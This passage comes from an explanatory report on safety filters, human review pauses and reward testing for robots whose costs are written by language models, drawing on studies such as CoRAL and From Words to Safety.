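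Rules about the surroundings have to change with the task. A general ban on toppling objects, for example, would have prevented one of Liang and colleagues' real-robot tasks, which was to knock over a Coke can. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, therefore let people state safety rules in ordinary language, separately from the task. For a wheeled robot, a language model turns an instruction such as "be quiet around the bed" into a form listing the object, the distance to keep from it and the maximum speeds. At every control step, a filter simulates the proposed motion. If the predicted safety margin is too small, one version of the filter substitutes the safest motion it can find.

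The task's cost cannot outweigh such a rule, but a person has to think of the rule and the camera has to detect the bed. Feng and colleagues also give no formal guarantee, because the filter searches at random over a short horizon. They rely partly on the robot being able to stop within a few steps. A legged robot in mid-stride may not be able to stop safely, so the filter in *Shield-Loco* (2026) searches for other footholds when it predicts that the planned ones would break a rule. Filters can also be too strict. One in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag by preventing it from lifting the bag.

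### Pausing for review

Run-time planning has no training stage, so review does not happen by default, but engineers can add it by making the robot wait until someone has approved the new cost. Liang and colleagues let their users choose between running new code in the simulator and running it on a real robot, so a pause was already part of the interface.

The main drawback of these checks is the time they take. CoRAL's six tasks took the real arm between 9 and 25 seconds on average. Watching each one in simulation first, at normal speed, would at least double that. If a review took 56 seconds, like the median exchange in the study by Liang and colleagues, it would last two to six times as long as the task. Twenty instructions for clearing a table would need almost 19 minutes of review. That may be acceptable when a factory sets up a job it will repeat for months, but people in a kitchen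 would probably start approving costs without looking at them.

Pausing for review is also awkward in the middle of a task. If the language model revises the cost while the arm is holding a pan of hot water, the robot needs a safe way to wait, which engineers would have to design and test. People and objects may also have moved since the review, so the approval may no longer fit the scene.

Reusing approved costs would save some of this time. CoRAL stores costs that worked and can reuse one for a similar task without having the language model write a new one. Engineers could review the stored costs between jobs and require a pause only for new ones. Approval would still provide less assurance than it does with a trained policy, because the planner would compute new motions from the same cost in each new scene.

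Another possibility is to bring back a training stage. Liang and colleagues could not run their planner directly on the real four-legged robot, which needs very frequent feedback to control its legs, so they trained policies that take the terms of the language model's reward as an input. Engineers can test such a policy before anyone gives it an instruction, but they cannot test every reward it might receive. Ten terms with five possible settings each would give almost ten million combinations, and the language model could output one that nobody had tested.
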